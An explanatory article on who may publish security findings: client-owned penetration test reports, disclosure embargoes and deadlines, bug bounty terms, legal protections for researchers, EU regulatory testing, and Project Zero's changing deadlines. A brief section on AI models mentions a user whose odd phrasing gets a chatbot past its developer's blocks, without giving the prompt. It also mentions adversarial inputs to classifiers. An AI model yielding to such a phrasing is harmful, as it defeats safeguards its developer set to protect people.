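# Who may publish a security finding: client-owned assessments, disclosure deadlines and flaws in AI systems

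## Two ways a flaw is found, and who may speak about it

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling others about a security flaw in a computer system, usually the company that can repair it first and the people who depend on it later. Apart from what their own staff find, companies learn of flaws in their products in two main ways. They pay specialists to look for them, or a stranger finds one and reports it. Who may publish a finding, and when, depends largely on which way it was found, even if the facts reported are the same.

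### Terms and an example

Much of the vocabulary comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten.

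In an invented example, employers install a payroll product on their own servers, and employees log in to see their payslips and update their bank details. The software checks that a user has logged in, but not that the requested record belongs to that user. Any employee can change one number in a request to read a colleague's salary or replace the colleague's bank account with another. No rule in the manual forbids this, but every employer assumes that it cannot happen, so the missing check is a vulnerability. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. In this case, it could be a short script that steps through the employee numbers and redirects every salary to one account. A patch is an update that repairs the flaw, here by adding the check. The vendor is the company that makes the product and is responsible for repairing it.

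CERT/CC also distinguishes a product from an instance, which is one installation of it. If a single employer has set up its payroll server carelessly, only that employer has a problem. But the missing check is in the product, so every employer that runs the software has the flaw, and none of them can see it. People other than the vendor therefore have an interest in hearing about it.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, which the system's owner commissions and which ends in a report. The glossary entry NIST's *penetration testing*, from the US standards agency, describes assessors who try to defeat a system's security features, typically while working under specific constraints. A finder is a person or team that discovers a flaw although the vendor never hired them to look for it. (The definition in CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* is wider and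 takes in anyone who identifies a vulnerability.)

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling the vendor privately first, so it can prepare a fix before anyone publishes the details. When all goes well, the vendor confirms the report and says when the patch will be ready, the finder may test the patch, and both publish on an agreed day. In *Everything Old Is New Again*, a conference talk from August 2025, the lawyer Kendra Albert describes this practice as the compromise that settled a debate from thirty years ago. Advocates of full disclosure had argued that companies would not fix their bugs unless someone publicly criticized them, and companies had answered that publication led to attacks on unpatched flaws.

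The compromise works as long as the two sides agree on a date. When they disagree, the outcome depends on what the person who knows about the flaw has promised.

### The tester's promise

Suppose the payroll vendor hires a testing firm. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of a practitioners' guide called the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), recommends a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before any detailed discussion of scope that precedes the contract. It also says that no testing should begin without a signed "Permission to Test". The firm gets paid and may get source code and working logins. It also gets the vendor's written consent to acts that could otherwise be crimes.

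In exchange it promises confidentiality. When one of its testers notices the missing check, the finding goes into an encrypted report for the vendor. The report is client-owned, which means the contract lets the party that commissioned it decide who may see it. Even if the tester rightly concludes that the vendor is neglecting the flaw, publishing it would breach the contract.

### The finder's freedom

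Now suppose that an outsider, who works for none of the parties and has signed nothing, finds the same missing check. She reports the flaw to the vendor and agrees to keep quiet for a while. This agreement is called an embargo. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* distinguishes it from an NDA, which is a binding contract that can bring civil or even criminal penalties if broken. An embargo is an informal agreement among peers, which any participant may refuse, or leave at any time and for any reason. The consequences of leaving are mostly reputational, since vendors and coordinators may not want to work with that person again.

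A disclosure deadline needs even less agreement than an embargo. The finder sets a period when reporting the flaw and publishes when it ends, even if there is no fix. Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero (2019), used to put a notice in each initial report that began: "This bug is subject to a 90 day disclosure deadline." The vendor did not have to sign anything, because the team was only announcing what it would do with its own information.

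A finder's "right to publish" is for the most part an ordinary freedom rather than a special entitlement. The outsider may publish because she never agreed not to, and the tester had the same freedom until he gave it up in exchange for payment.

### The same flaw, day by day

The vendor behaves the same way in both versions of the story, to isolate the effect of the promise. It confirms the flaw within a week and releases a patch on day 47, with release notes that mention only "maintenance". The outsider's rule is to publish everything on day 90. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* currently has the same rule, although the team plans to shorten the period.

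| Day | Vendor, in both cases | Customers and public, if a hired tester found the flaw | Customers and public, if an outsider found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Receives the full details | Know nothing | Know nothing |
| 7 | Has confirmed the flaw | Know nothing | Know nothing (Project Zero would soon name the product and the date of its report) |
| 47 | Releases the patch | Customers know of a "maintenance" update; the public knows nothing | Customers know of a "maintenance" update; the public knows nothing |
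| 90 | Has nothing new to learn about the flaw | No change | Both can read what the flaw was and which update repairs it |
| 120 | No change | No change; an employer that skipped the update has no reason to hurry | An employer that skipped the update can tell that it is at risk, and so can a thief |

Up to day 90 the two cases barely differ. After that, customers in the tester's case depend on the vendor to publish an advisory. The vendor can do so at any time, and official advice is that it should. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), issued in July by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, tells vendors to give flaws in their products a public catalogue number whether insiders or outsiders discovered them. It also warns against "silent fixes" like the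 one on day 47, and cites CERT/CC's observation that customers are far less likely to install a repair when the release notes do not mention the flaw. A conscientious vendor would therefore produce something close to the outcome in the right-hand column, which the outsider can produce without the vendor's consent.

The gap widens if the vendor never writes a patch. In the tester's case, customers and the public may then never hear of the flaw. Under Project Zero's rule, the outsider publishes on day 90 whether the vendor patches the flaw on day 47, on day 90 or never. If there is no patch, employers learn from the publication that they should switch off the self-service page, but thieves also learn how to write the script.

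The table probably understates what attackers know between day 47 and day 90, because anyone with both versions of the software can compare them and see which check is new. Silvanovich (2026) writes for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI models have made this so fast that assuming no delay between patch and exploit is now a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attackers' behaviour. On that view, the danger is greatest during the patch gap, the time between a fix's release and when users install it. In this example, the "maintenance" label lengthens that gap in both cases.

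### Limits that need no promise

The right-hand column also applies only if the outsider is willing to come forward. She has no contract with the vendor to break, but she may have broken a law in finding the flaw. Anti-hacking laws mainly concern how a finder got into a system, and much less what she says afterwards. If she installed a trial copy on her own machine and filled it with made-up employee records, she has touched nobody else's data. Her position is much weaker if she tried the trick on her employer's live server and read a colleague's payslip.

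In the United States the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Research qualifies if someone does it solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, designs it to avoid harm, and uses the results mainly to make systems safer. Finding flaws to extort their owners does not qualify. The department also said that violating an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge. It intended to focus on people who have no authorisation at all, or who knowingly go from a part of a computer that is open to them into one that is not, such as other users' email. A colleague's payslip is close to that last example, so the outsider with the live server would be relying on her good faith. The policy binds only federal prosecutors. It does not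 change civil liability under the Act or the separate state laws, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, so a vendor could still sue.

British finders have less protection. The government has promised a statutory defence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, but people who had seen the plans told reporters in May 2026 that it would cover very little. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the defence would apply only to scanning internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, before they could confirm it was real. Only British nationals with a particular professional accreditation would qualify, and about 300 people hold that accreditation in a sector that employs nearly 70,000.

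Vendors can fill some of this gap with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows stated rules. The sample wording from CISA and its partners commits the vendor to treat such research as authorised, and to make that authorisation known if a third party sues. The promise covers only finders who follow the vendor's policy, so if the vendor writes a duty of confidentiality into that policy, a finder who wants the protection has to accept the duty.

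### Bug bounties

A bug bounty adds money to this exchange. The vendor offers rewards to anyone who reports a flaw, often through a company that runs such programmes for many clients, and the finder accepts the programme's terms. Nobody hired her, so she starts out like the outsider, but once she agrees to keep the finding confidential, she is in much the same position as the tester. CERT/CC observes that many bounty programmes amount to NDAs. A finder who speaks early loses the reward and, in some programmes, the promise of amnesty for having broken into the system.

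How much freedom she gives up depends on the programme's settings. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, the rules of one large bounty platform, allow several. If the outsider reports the payroll flaw through HackerOne, and asks to publish on day 47, the same day the vendor marks it as resolved, the default setting makes the report public by day 77 unless someone objects. That is sooner than under her own 90-day rule. Under "mutual agreement", the vendor can refuse. If it never answers, she may publish after 180 days, on day 227, provided she has sent regular reminders and the programme's own policy does not forbid it. If the vendor has disabled disclosure, she may not publish any report, even one the vendor has dismissed as not applicable. Private programmes, which finders join by invitation, impose strict non-disclosure by default, and HackerOne advises anyone who intends to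 publish to stay out of them.

Bugcrowd, another platform, recommends coordinated disclosure for new public programmes, but the finder still needs the programme owner's explicit permission to publish. If the terms are missing or ambiguous, the finder may not publish. The same default covers one of the penetration-testing services that Bugcrowd sells, so a bounty hunter and a hired tester can work under the same restrictions.

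A finder can avoid all this by turning down the money. Jonathan Leitschuh did so after finding a serious flaw in the Mac version of Zoom, the video-conferencing program. Zoom offered him a bounty through Bugcrowd, with an NDA attached. According to an investigation by the magazine *CSO*, which dotat.at excerpts, he declined the payment, gave Zoom 90 days, and published when the company had not shipped a patch. Zoom fixed the flaw after the resulting bad press. Schneier on Security's *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence* reproduces his later comment on bounty programmes that "they are trying to buy researcher silence". One case cannot show that bounties usually work that way, but it does show the effect of the NDA, since he would have needed permission to speak about the flaw if he had taken the money.

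Refusing confidentiality terms is harder when a bounty platform is the only way to report a flaw. Albert objects that companies sometimes direct all reports to such platforms and accept them only under confidentiality terms that can last for ever, so the vendor gets its period of secrecy without the public disclosure that was supposed to follow. Albert thinks courts would not necessarily enforce every such term, though few finders will want to be the test case. CISA and its partners similarly urge vendors to check that an outside bounty programme does not use an NDA to prevent coordinated disclosure.

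### Flaws in AI models

AI models complicate this distinction. A member of the public might discover that an odd phrasing gets a chatbot to produce instructions that its developer, the AI counterpart of the vendor, meant to block. Nobody asked her to look, and she has signed no NDA. But the payroll finder could install a copy at home, whereas many of the strongest models run only on their developers' machines. She used this one through an account, which she opened by accepting the developer's terms. Other people examine models by invitation, with access that the public lacks, and their position looks more like the tester's.

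It may also be unclear whom to tell. CERT/CC published a notice about a weakness in every classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. Slightly altered inputs could make these classifiers give wrong answers. No single vendor could fix the weakness, and CERT/CC could not tell which products contained such a classifier. Does someone who finds a flaw in a model resemble the tester, who made a promise in return for access, or the outsider, who made none?

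## The case for letting the client own the report

Before the work begins, a hired tester gives up the freedom to publish. The course of one test, from the first meeting to the last document, shows what the client gains from this and why testers accept the terms.

### A commissioned test from start to finish

The payroll vendor hires a testing firm, and the two start by setting the scope, meaning which systems the testers may attack. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a NIST manual for US federal agencies, recommends listing the permitted systems by network address and adding an "exclude list" of systems that the testers must leave alone. If another company hosts one of the systems, that company usually has to consent in writing too. PTES points out that a client cannot give consent on behalf of its suppliers, so a tester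 who attacks a supplier's machine with only the client's permission may be breaking the law.

The rules of engagement, which come next, set out how the testers will work and authorise acts that the client's own policies normally forbid, such as breaking into its servers. The template in the NIST manual has entries for the testers' names, their hours and tools, how they handle data, and what everyone does if a test damages the network or a real attacker turns up. The leader of the test team and the client's senior managers sign the completed document.

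By this stage the client also controls the results. Scarfone and colleagues note that the client's legal department may require outside testers to sign agreements that prohibit them from "disclosing any sensitive, proprietary, or otherwise restricted information to unapproved entities". PTES's *Post Exploitation*, a chapter on what testers may do once inside a system, prohibits sharing data "with third parties without the clients prior consent". Neither clause mentions ownership, but the client controls the report because it decides who may read it. That would be true even if the testing firm held the copyright.

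During the test, the testers log what they do so that the client can tell their activity from a real attack. If they notice the missing check on the third day, they alert the client's named contact immediately rather than waiting for the report, as the NIST manual tells testers to do for any critical flaw. They also try to avoid taking sensitive data as proof that they reached it. PTES suggests a screenshot of the database's structure and file permissions instead of anyone's records.

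The firm then writes a draft, and the vendor's engineers comment on it. They might show that one finding is a false alarm, or argue that another should be rated less severe. This review can make the report more accurate, but it also gives the client a chance to ask for a gentler one.

PTES's *Reporting* divides the document into an executive summary for managers and a technical report. The technical report lists the machines the testers attacked, which ones they got into and by what steps, how much access they gained, what data they could reach, and which of the client's defences detected them. Testers leave passwords out or mask them so that no reader can reconstruct them.

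Nothing obliges the client to repair what the testers found. Include Security's *Misinterpreted*, a blog post by a testing firm, treats repair as a business decision because testers do not know the client's budget or how much the client values each feature. If the client wants a repair, Scarfone and colleagues recommend trying it on a copy of the system, getting approval from whoever manages changes, and then installing and checking it. The most reliable check is a retest that repeats the original attack. Having the responsible staff sign a statement that they did the work is cheaper, but the manual warns that it is risky not to verify the repair technically.

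A firm may retest before delivering the final report, or deliver the report first and retest within a period the contract sets, as PTES recommends. Include Security writes a separate remediation report, which confirms the repairs and gives the client's reasons for leaving any flaws in place.

Finally, under the PTES guidelines, testers destroy all the data they gathered once the client accepts the final report, and give the client proof that they have done so. Some organisations bar outside testers from accessing the test data after that point, according to the NIST manual. A tester who later suspects that the vendor has ignored the missing check may therefore have no evidence left to show anyone. But practice differs here too, and Include Security uses its past reports when clients return for another test of the same system.

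### What outsiders get instead

A client's customers who ask about a test usually get something shorter than the report. HALOCK, another firm that sells penetration tests, recommends a summary covering the scope, the approach, the testers' qualifications and the results by category. The summary is meant to give the customer "comfort" that the client tests regularly and is dealing with the main findings.

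The full report's executive summary would be unsuitable for publication because it is written for the client's own managers. In PTES's sample report, the summary discloses that the worst flaw was default passwords on the company's public website, and an attacker would need little more than that.

An attestation letter contains even less than a summary, confirming only that a test took place. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) specifies one such document for tests that financial regulators oversee. The document must give the dates of the test, the business functions in scope, any of those functions that were not tested, the length of the attack phase, whether the firm used its own staff as testers, and which documents the authority examined, but it does not have to include the findings.

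Applied to the payroll product, the four kinds of document might tell an employer the following:

| Document | What an employer could learn | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | Any employee can change a colleague's bank details, and how | Whether the vendor has since repaired the flaw |
| Remediation report | The vendor repaired the flaw, or chose not to and why | Anything about parts of the product outside the scope |
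| Summary for outsiders | Testers spent two weeks on the product and found one serious access-control flaw | Where the flaw is, and what to switch off until a patch arrives |
| Attestation letter | A named firm tested the product in March | Whether the testers found anything |

HALOCK offers a compromise for customers who insist on the details. The client invites them to its offices to read a printed copy. They see everything but leave without a file they could lose or forward.

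### Why practitioners want reports kept private

Testers worry first about what an attacker could do with the report. Scarfone and colleagues warn that its contents would give an adversary "a blueprint and roadmap for exploiting the organization's information systems". They advise clients to encrypt reports, store them apart from the everyday network and limit access to people whose jobs require it. HALOCK adds that a client has little control over where a report goes after sending it to an outsider.

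How long this danger lasts depends on what the testers examined. Thieves can no longer exploit the missing check once every employer has installed the patch. A report on a company's network stays useful to them for longer, because it describes how the network is laid out and which attacks went undetected. It may also describe flaws that the client has decided not to fix, so there is no repair date after which publishing them becomes safe.

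A second reason is that a client who expected the results to be published would have good reason to give testers less access. According to the NIST manual, testers who can read the source code of custom software tend to find its defects more efficiently than testers who can only attack it from outside. Include Security lists the lack of source code as one reason a test may find little. Some clients also let testers attack live business systems, although the European Commission acknowledges that this can crash those systems or corrupt, lose or expose data. The argument doesn't apply to uninvited finders, who work with whatever they can already reach.

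Practitioners also argue that owners will commission more thorough tests if the results stay private. The evidence is indirect but supports this. Include Security opens its post with a client's complaint: "I can't show this to my customers! I need a clean report!" Other clients told the firm they would lose business if customers saw any vulnerabilities. A client with that fear has a motive to buy a shallow test. If no one else will read the report, a thorough test costs the client only the fee and the repairs.

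Lawyers' behaviour after break-ins offers more support. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. It reports that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the victim's defences, and increasingly told them not to write a final report, because an opponent might obtain these documents in a lawsuit. Most of this evidence concerns breach reports, which explain how a break-in happened. But lawyers also said they tried to prevent risk assessment reports that showed "significant or glaring vulnerabilities", according to a passage from the study quoted in the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*.

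This evidence shows that people write less down when they expect hostile readers, though it doesn't measure how much deeper private tests go. The European Commission seems to have had a similar concern about regulators. It strongly encourages authorities to consider keeping the officials who manage a bank's test away from supervising that bank during the test, partly because the test is meant to help the bank learn.

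The last argument is that many findings concern one company's network and no one else's. Among the common causes of flaws, Scarfone and colleagues list late patching, weak passwords, outdated antivirus files and unauthorised machines on the network. If a company published such findings, it would help its attackers, and no other company would have anything to install in response. (Its customers might still like to know how carefully it looks after their data.)

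This argument is strong when the flaw is in what CERT/CC calls an instance, but weak when the flaw is in a product, as the missing check is.

The argument is also awkward if an employer commissions the test. Suppose its testers find the missing check while examining the company's own network. The employer now controls a report about somebody else's product, and under a typical confidentiality clause the testers need its consent before they can warn the vendor. PTES addresses a similar problem with cloud services by recommending that testers have a security contact at the provider in case they find a flaw that may affect other customers. Employers could agree to the same rule for software they install themselves. The burden on them would be small, and the finding would reach the only company that can repair the product.

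### How a client can misuse its control

The client chooses what the testers examine, who does the testing and who reads the results. Any of these choices can keep a flaw hidden, whether or not the client intends it.

Scope is the easiest to get wrong innocently. The NIST manual's example of a system that might belong on the exclude list is a payroll database that a company considers too critical for a particular kind of testing. Excluding it is sensible, because a test could crash the system on payday. But the employer would then probably receive a report that didn't mention the missing check, and a business partner who saw only the summary might find that reassuring.

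Include Security describes several other ways to get a "clean" report from an insecure system. The client may pay for only a week of testing on a very large application, or supply a test environment where some features do not work. It may not provide accounts for every type of user. In the payroll product, testers who had only an administrator's login might never notice what an ordinary employee can do by changing a number. Scarfone and colleagues add that staff sometimes tighten their settings for a test and loosen them afterwards.

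The choice of tester creates a different problem, because the firm that writes the report usually hopes for more work from the company it is about. PTES tells testing firms that existing customers are the best source of future business, and suggests that a report's conclusion should end "on a positive note". This is ordinary commercial advice, and it does not show that testers suppress findings. Firms also have to protect their reputation with other readers, such as auditors and clients' customers. Still, a client that wants few findings can hire an honest but less skilled tester.

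Finally, a client can read an accurate report and do nothing. Include Security says this is sometimes reasonable, because a repair can cost more than it is worth to the business. But the client may count only its own losses. If a thief redirects an employee's salary, the employee and the employer suffer the loss, and the vendor may never pay for it. A client can also keep the worst findings out of writing. PTES advises testers to ask what they may write down and what they should report only verbally, and says some organisations have "very good reasons" for limiting what they receive in writing.

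Suppressed penetration test reports are hard to document because the people who could describe them have promised not to. The closest well-documented case involves a breach report that a law firm withheld from its own former client. The lawyer Neil Jacobs describes it in a guest post for Include Security, *Think that having your lawyer engage your penetration testing consultancy will help*. Wengui, a Chinese dissident, hired Clark Hill to help him seek asylum in the United States. Soon afterwards, hackers broke into the firm in what looked like a targeted attack by the Chinese government, and his asylum application appeared online.

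Wengui sued the firm Clark Hill for failing to protect his data. Clark Hill had hired a consultant to find out what had happened but refused to give him the consultant's report. According to WSGR's *Court Orders Production of Data Breach Forensic Report* (2021), the firm said he already had all the relevant material, including documents from a separate investigation by its usual security supplier. On January 12, 2021, a federal court in Washington ordered the firm to produce the report.

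So the person whose secrets had leaked needed a lawsuit and a court order to read the explanation. The comparison with penetration tests is limited, because a company being sued has a reason for secrecy that most companies commissioning a routine test do not have.

Forcing every client to publish would stop clients from burying reports, but it would probably give them more reason to narrow the scope and look for an undemanding tester, because they would know the public would read the results. Having someone other than the client approve the scope and the tester would address both problems without requiring publication.

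### Financial regulators

The European Union adopted roughly this solution for finance in its 2022 Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Article 26 requires certain financial firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test, normally at least every three years. The testers imitate, on live systems, attackers likely to target that firm. The authorities decide which firms must take part, based on each firm's importance to the financial system and exposure to risk.

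The client loses some of its usual choices. It proposes which functions to test, but it must explain why it leaves out any critical or important function, and the authority must approve the selection. The authority can also block the client from hiring testers who do not meet the standards. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, an outside team normally needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The attack phase must last at least 12 weeks. The largest banks may use only outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff with approval, but must bring in outsiders for every third test.

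The results are also much harder to bury. The testers report to the firm within four weeks of the end of the attack phase. The firm's defenders have ten weeks from the same date to submit their own report, which includes their assessment of the testers' findings. The firm passes both reports to the officials managing the test. Once the authority confirms that the reports are complete, the firm has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. The summary must cover the attack paths, the vulnerabilities and their seriousness, and the root causes of successful attacks. For each finding, the plan must name who is responsible and explain the risk of doing nothing.

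Nobody else gains a right to see these documents. DORA requires contracts with outside testers to ensure that the handling of results does "not create risks to the financial entity", and the Commission's rules forbid "unauthorised disclosure of test results". Authorities can ask firms to remove sensitive information from the reports they submit, perhaps because a regulator with a collection of such reports would be an attractive target for attackers. At the end, the firm receives the attestation described above, which is meant to let authorities in other countries recognise the test. A depositor who saw it would learn nothing about the flaws.

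Regulators supervise ordinary tests less closely. Most financial firms must run these tests at least yearly on systems that support critical or important functions. According to FMA's *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, firms should have detailed reports with severity ratings and proof that they have dealt with the vulnerabilities, and must make their documentation available to the authorities. This makes clients accountable to a regulator that can see the findings, without revealing them to attackers. But the rules cover only one industry, and they involve the payroll vendor only if a financial firm depends on its services.

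### Customers with bargaining power

Customers can demand results by contract, and DORA requires some of them to do so. When a supplier's technology supports a critical or important function, the financial firm's contract must include "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", and the supplier must cooperate in the firm's threat-led tests. If an inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's other clients, the two sides may agree on another form of assurance.

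A bank can therefore insist on seeing more than a letter. A shop with ten employees that uses the same supplier has no such right and little bargaining power. It may draw conclusions from a refusal, but it will get a summary at best. Customers who see the full report can protect themselves, but if they had to promise confidentiality first, they usually cannot tell others what they learned. Customers' demands to see reports also give clients a reason to ask for the "clean" reports that Include Security complains about.

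### Courts

In the United States, some companies try to keep test results out of court by having their lawyers hire the testers. They hope for protection under attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and the work-product doctrine, which covers material prepared because of expected litigation. Jacobs doubts that this works for a penetration test. If the lawyer just forwards the report with a "here it is", a court is unlikely to treat it as privileged, even if every page is labelled that way.

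His main examples are breach reports. Capital One had used the same security consultant regularly since 2015. After a major breach, the bank had its outside law firm engage that consultant to write a special report, and customers suing the bank asked for it. In 2020 the judge ordered the bank to hand it over. As Jacobs recounts the ruling, the bank paid for the report from its budget for "cyber expense", the law firm had not done enough to lead the investigation, and the consultant would have produced much the same document without any lawsuit.

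The Clark Hill court reasoned similarly that companies investigate cyberattacks as a normal part of business. Meal, Visser and Cohen explain in *Privilege Lessons From Clark Hill Cybersecurity Doc Ruling* that neither protection applied to the report. Neither case decided whether penetration tests are protected. By the same logic, though, a routine annual test should be harder to protect than a breach report, because the company would have commissioned it even if no one was likely to sue.

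Courts usually act too late to prevent the harm, because they normally order a report to be produced only after a breach and a lawsuit. The report then goes to the opposing side, who may not be free to publish it. The order can also cover only what somebody wrote down. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire*, a law firm's note to clients, warns that an unprotected breach report can become "a roadmap for plaintiffs". Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*, a guide from another law firm, says that some courts are sceptical of privilege claims and suggests that companies consider managing who receives updates on an investigation and how.

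Such precautions can weaken security. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers insisted on hiring investigators unfamiliar with the client's network, limited who inside the company could read the conclusions, and frequently refused to share written documentation with insurers or regulators. The Capital One ruling gives companies a legal reason to hire an outside investigator they haven't used before, even though their regular consultant would understand the systems better. Lawyers are often in a position to make these choices. CrowdStrike, a large security firm, reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

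Schwarcz and colleagues propose that material from a breach investigation be confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, and that in return the company disclose specific evidence and analysis about the attack. This would also suit a penetration test of a product. The payroll vendor could keep the full report private, including its account of failed attacks and internal systems, and publish an advisory with nearly all that employers need from it, namely the missing check and the update that repairs it.

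### Clients and funders who publish

A client that controls a report has the right to publish it. A funder that pays for an audit of someone else's software, such as a free program maintained by volunteers, can make publication a condition of the funding.

If the client promises before the test begins that it will publish the report, it cannot hold back a bad result without breaking its word, although it still has a motive to keep the scope small. If it decides after reading the report, it will be more inclined to publish a flattering one, and published reports will make software look safer than it is. A funder has less to fear from a long list of findings, since it has no customers to lose, and it can insist on a wide scope. But it can do so only for projects that it chooses to pay for and whose owners agree to the terms, so a vendor that sells closed software and does not need the money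 can decline.

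## The case for a deadline the finder controls

A vendor that declines an audit can still receive an uninvited report, and the finder who sent it is free to publish even if the vendor ignores it. Disclosure deadlines came out of a long argument about how much warning the vendor should get before publication and who should decide when the time is up.

### From no warning to 45 days

Under full disclosure, the finder gives the details to everyone at once, so the vendor gets no warning. One reason to do this is to put pressure on the vendor. Another, given in Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010), is that attackers may already be using the flaw, so users should be able to take precautions immediately.

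Vendors complained that nobody had given them a chance, and some appealed to an "unwritten" standard of advance notice. In June 2000, a researcher using the name rain forest puppy (2000) replied with *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, a written policy that any finder could copy.

The second version of RFPolicy, published that October as *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000), gives vendors five working days to answer an email, not to repair the flaw. After that they must send a progress report at least every five working days. (The first version had allowed two days for making contact, followed by a five-day wait.) A vendor that kept in touch could expect as much time as it needed, "within fair reason". The policy therefore penalised vendors much more for failing to communicate than for slow repairs, and a vendor might have kept a flaw secret for a year by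 sending regular updates.

Hernan (2000) announced in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that, from October 9, 2000, CERT/CC would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they were first reported to it, with or without a patch. The rule still applies. CERT/CC explains that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and that a shorter period would not realistically help. It also rejects staying quiet until a fix exists because, in its experience, finders who see no responsible route to publication often feel they have to publish on their own to make the vendor act.

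But the 45 days are only a default. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It also negotiates other dates with vendors when it thinks it must, so a vendor with a good argument might still get more time. It does not promise to publish everything.

### Google's 90 days and the repairs to the rule

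For more than a decade, the researchers who later formed Project Zero let vendors choose the disclosure date. Project Zero writes in its FAQ that many fixes took over six months and that some flaws were never fixed. By 2010 Google was complaining that vendors used the phrase "responsible disclosure" to delay fixes indefinitely, sometimes for years, and that the phrase made anyone who published look irresponsible. It suggested 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for critical flaws in widely used software, and supported finders who set deadlines based on how complex the fix was. In 2013 it added a seven-day limit for critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to Internet News' *Is 7 Days Enough for Responsible Disclosure?* (2013).

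Project Zero started in 2014 and used one period, 90 days, for nearly everything. Google (2015) extended the 90-day deadline to the rest of the company the following February. It called 90 days "middle-of-the-road", since CERT/CC allowed 45, Yahoo 90 and ZDI, a programme that buys flaws from finders, 120. Nobody had derived the number from anything, but Google thought it suited the industry at the time, which implies that it should change when the industry does.

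Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy* reports that, in the first dispute, Google refused to withhold details of a Microsoft flaw for the two more days Microsoft reportedly needed to release its patch. Publishing at that point did little to hurry a vendor that had almost finished, and it gave attackers a two-day head start. In February 2015 Google added a grace period for vendors that scheduled a patch for release within 14 days after the deadline, giving them until the scheduled date. Google also moved deadlines that fell on a weekend or a US public holiday to the next working day.

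Until 2020, Project Zero's researchers could decide for themselves whether to publish as soon as a patch came out. Some vendors found this unpredictable, especially if they dealt with several members of the team. Willis (2020) also worried that the pressure for speed was encouraging superficial patches, which attackers could get round with small changes to their exploits. The team therefore tried waiting the full 90 days even when a patch came early. If a vendor patched on day 20, its users would have 70 days to install the update, and a vendor that needed longer could use all 90 days to look for the root cause and related flaws.

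It did not work as the team had hoped. Willis (2021) saw no significant change in how soon vendors patched, and vendors still complained that details came out before most users had updated. The team then split the period in two. Under "90+30", a vendor had 90 days to write a patch, and if it met that deadline, the details stayed private for another 30 days while users installed the patch. Willis admitted that this was a slight step backwards, because defenders would wait longer for details that help them test patches and detect attacks.

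Project Zero planned to start with periods that most vendors could meet and then shorten them. Willis thought "84+28" was likely for 2022, partly because multiples of seven would keep deadlines off weekends. Project Zero instead kept 90+30 until November 2026. Others, including the security firm Trail of Bits, copied the 90+30 policy.

A chipset maker may fix its driver promptly, but phone makers that use the driver still have to add the fix to their products and send it to customers. Willis called this delay the "upstream patch gap". In July 2025 Project Zero began warning the companies further down the chain. Within about a week of each report, it announced which vendor had received the report, which product it concerned and when the deadline would expire, but kept the technical details private.

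Willis acknowledged that the announcements would bring unwelcome attention to vendors with nobody downstream to warn, like the payroll company in the running example. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) expresses "mixed feelings" about the idea. The danger to users looks small, since attackers can already assume that any complicated product contains flaws. The announcements also let the public measure how long vendors take and check whether Project Zero keeps to its own rule, a benefit that Willis mentions only in passing.

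### Full X

On November 13, 2026, Project Zero abandoned most of these refinements, including the grace period and the extra 30 days. Under its new policy, called "Full X", it publishes X days after reporting the flaw, whether or not a patch exists. X is 90 for now, and falls to 60 on February 2, 2027 and to 30 on January 3, 2028.

Silvanovich gives two reasons. First, attackers can use AI models to find the same flaws and to work out a flaw from its patch. Second, Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. Agreeing with a vendor on whether a flaw was fixed often took several messages. The team will still track fixes, but they no longer affect the disclosure date, so software can apply the policy without human judgement.

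The table applies each version to the payroll flaw, assuming that attackers have not yet used the flaw and that a vendor aiming for day 100 asked for the grace period in any version that had one.

| Project Zero's rule | Patch on day 20 | Patch on day 47 | Patch on day 100 | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014: 90 days, or sooner if patched | From day 20 | From day 47 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| 2015: grace period added | From day 20 | From day 47 | From day 100 | Day 90 |
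| 2020: full 90 days | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 100 | Day 90 |
| 2021: 90+30 | Day 50 | Day 77 | Day 120 | Day 90 |
| November 2026: Full 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| February 2027: Full 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
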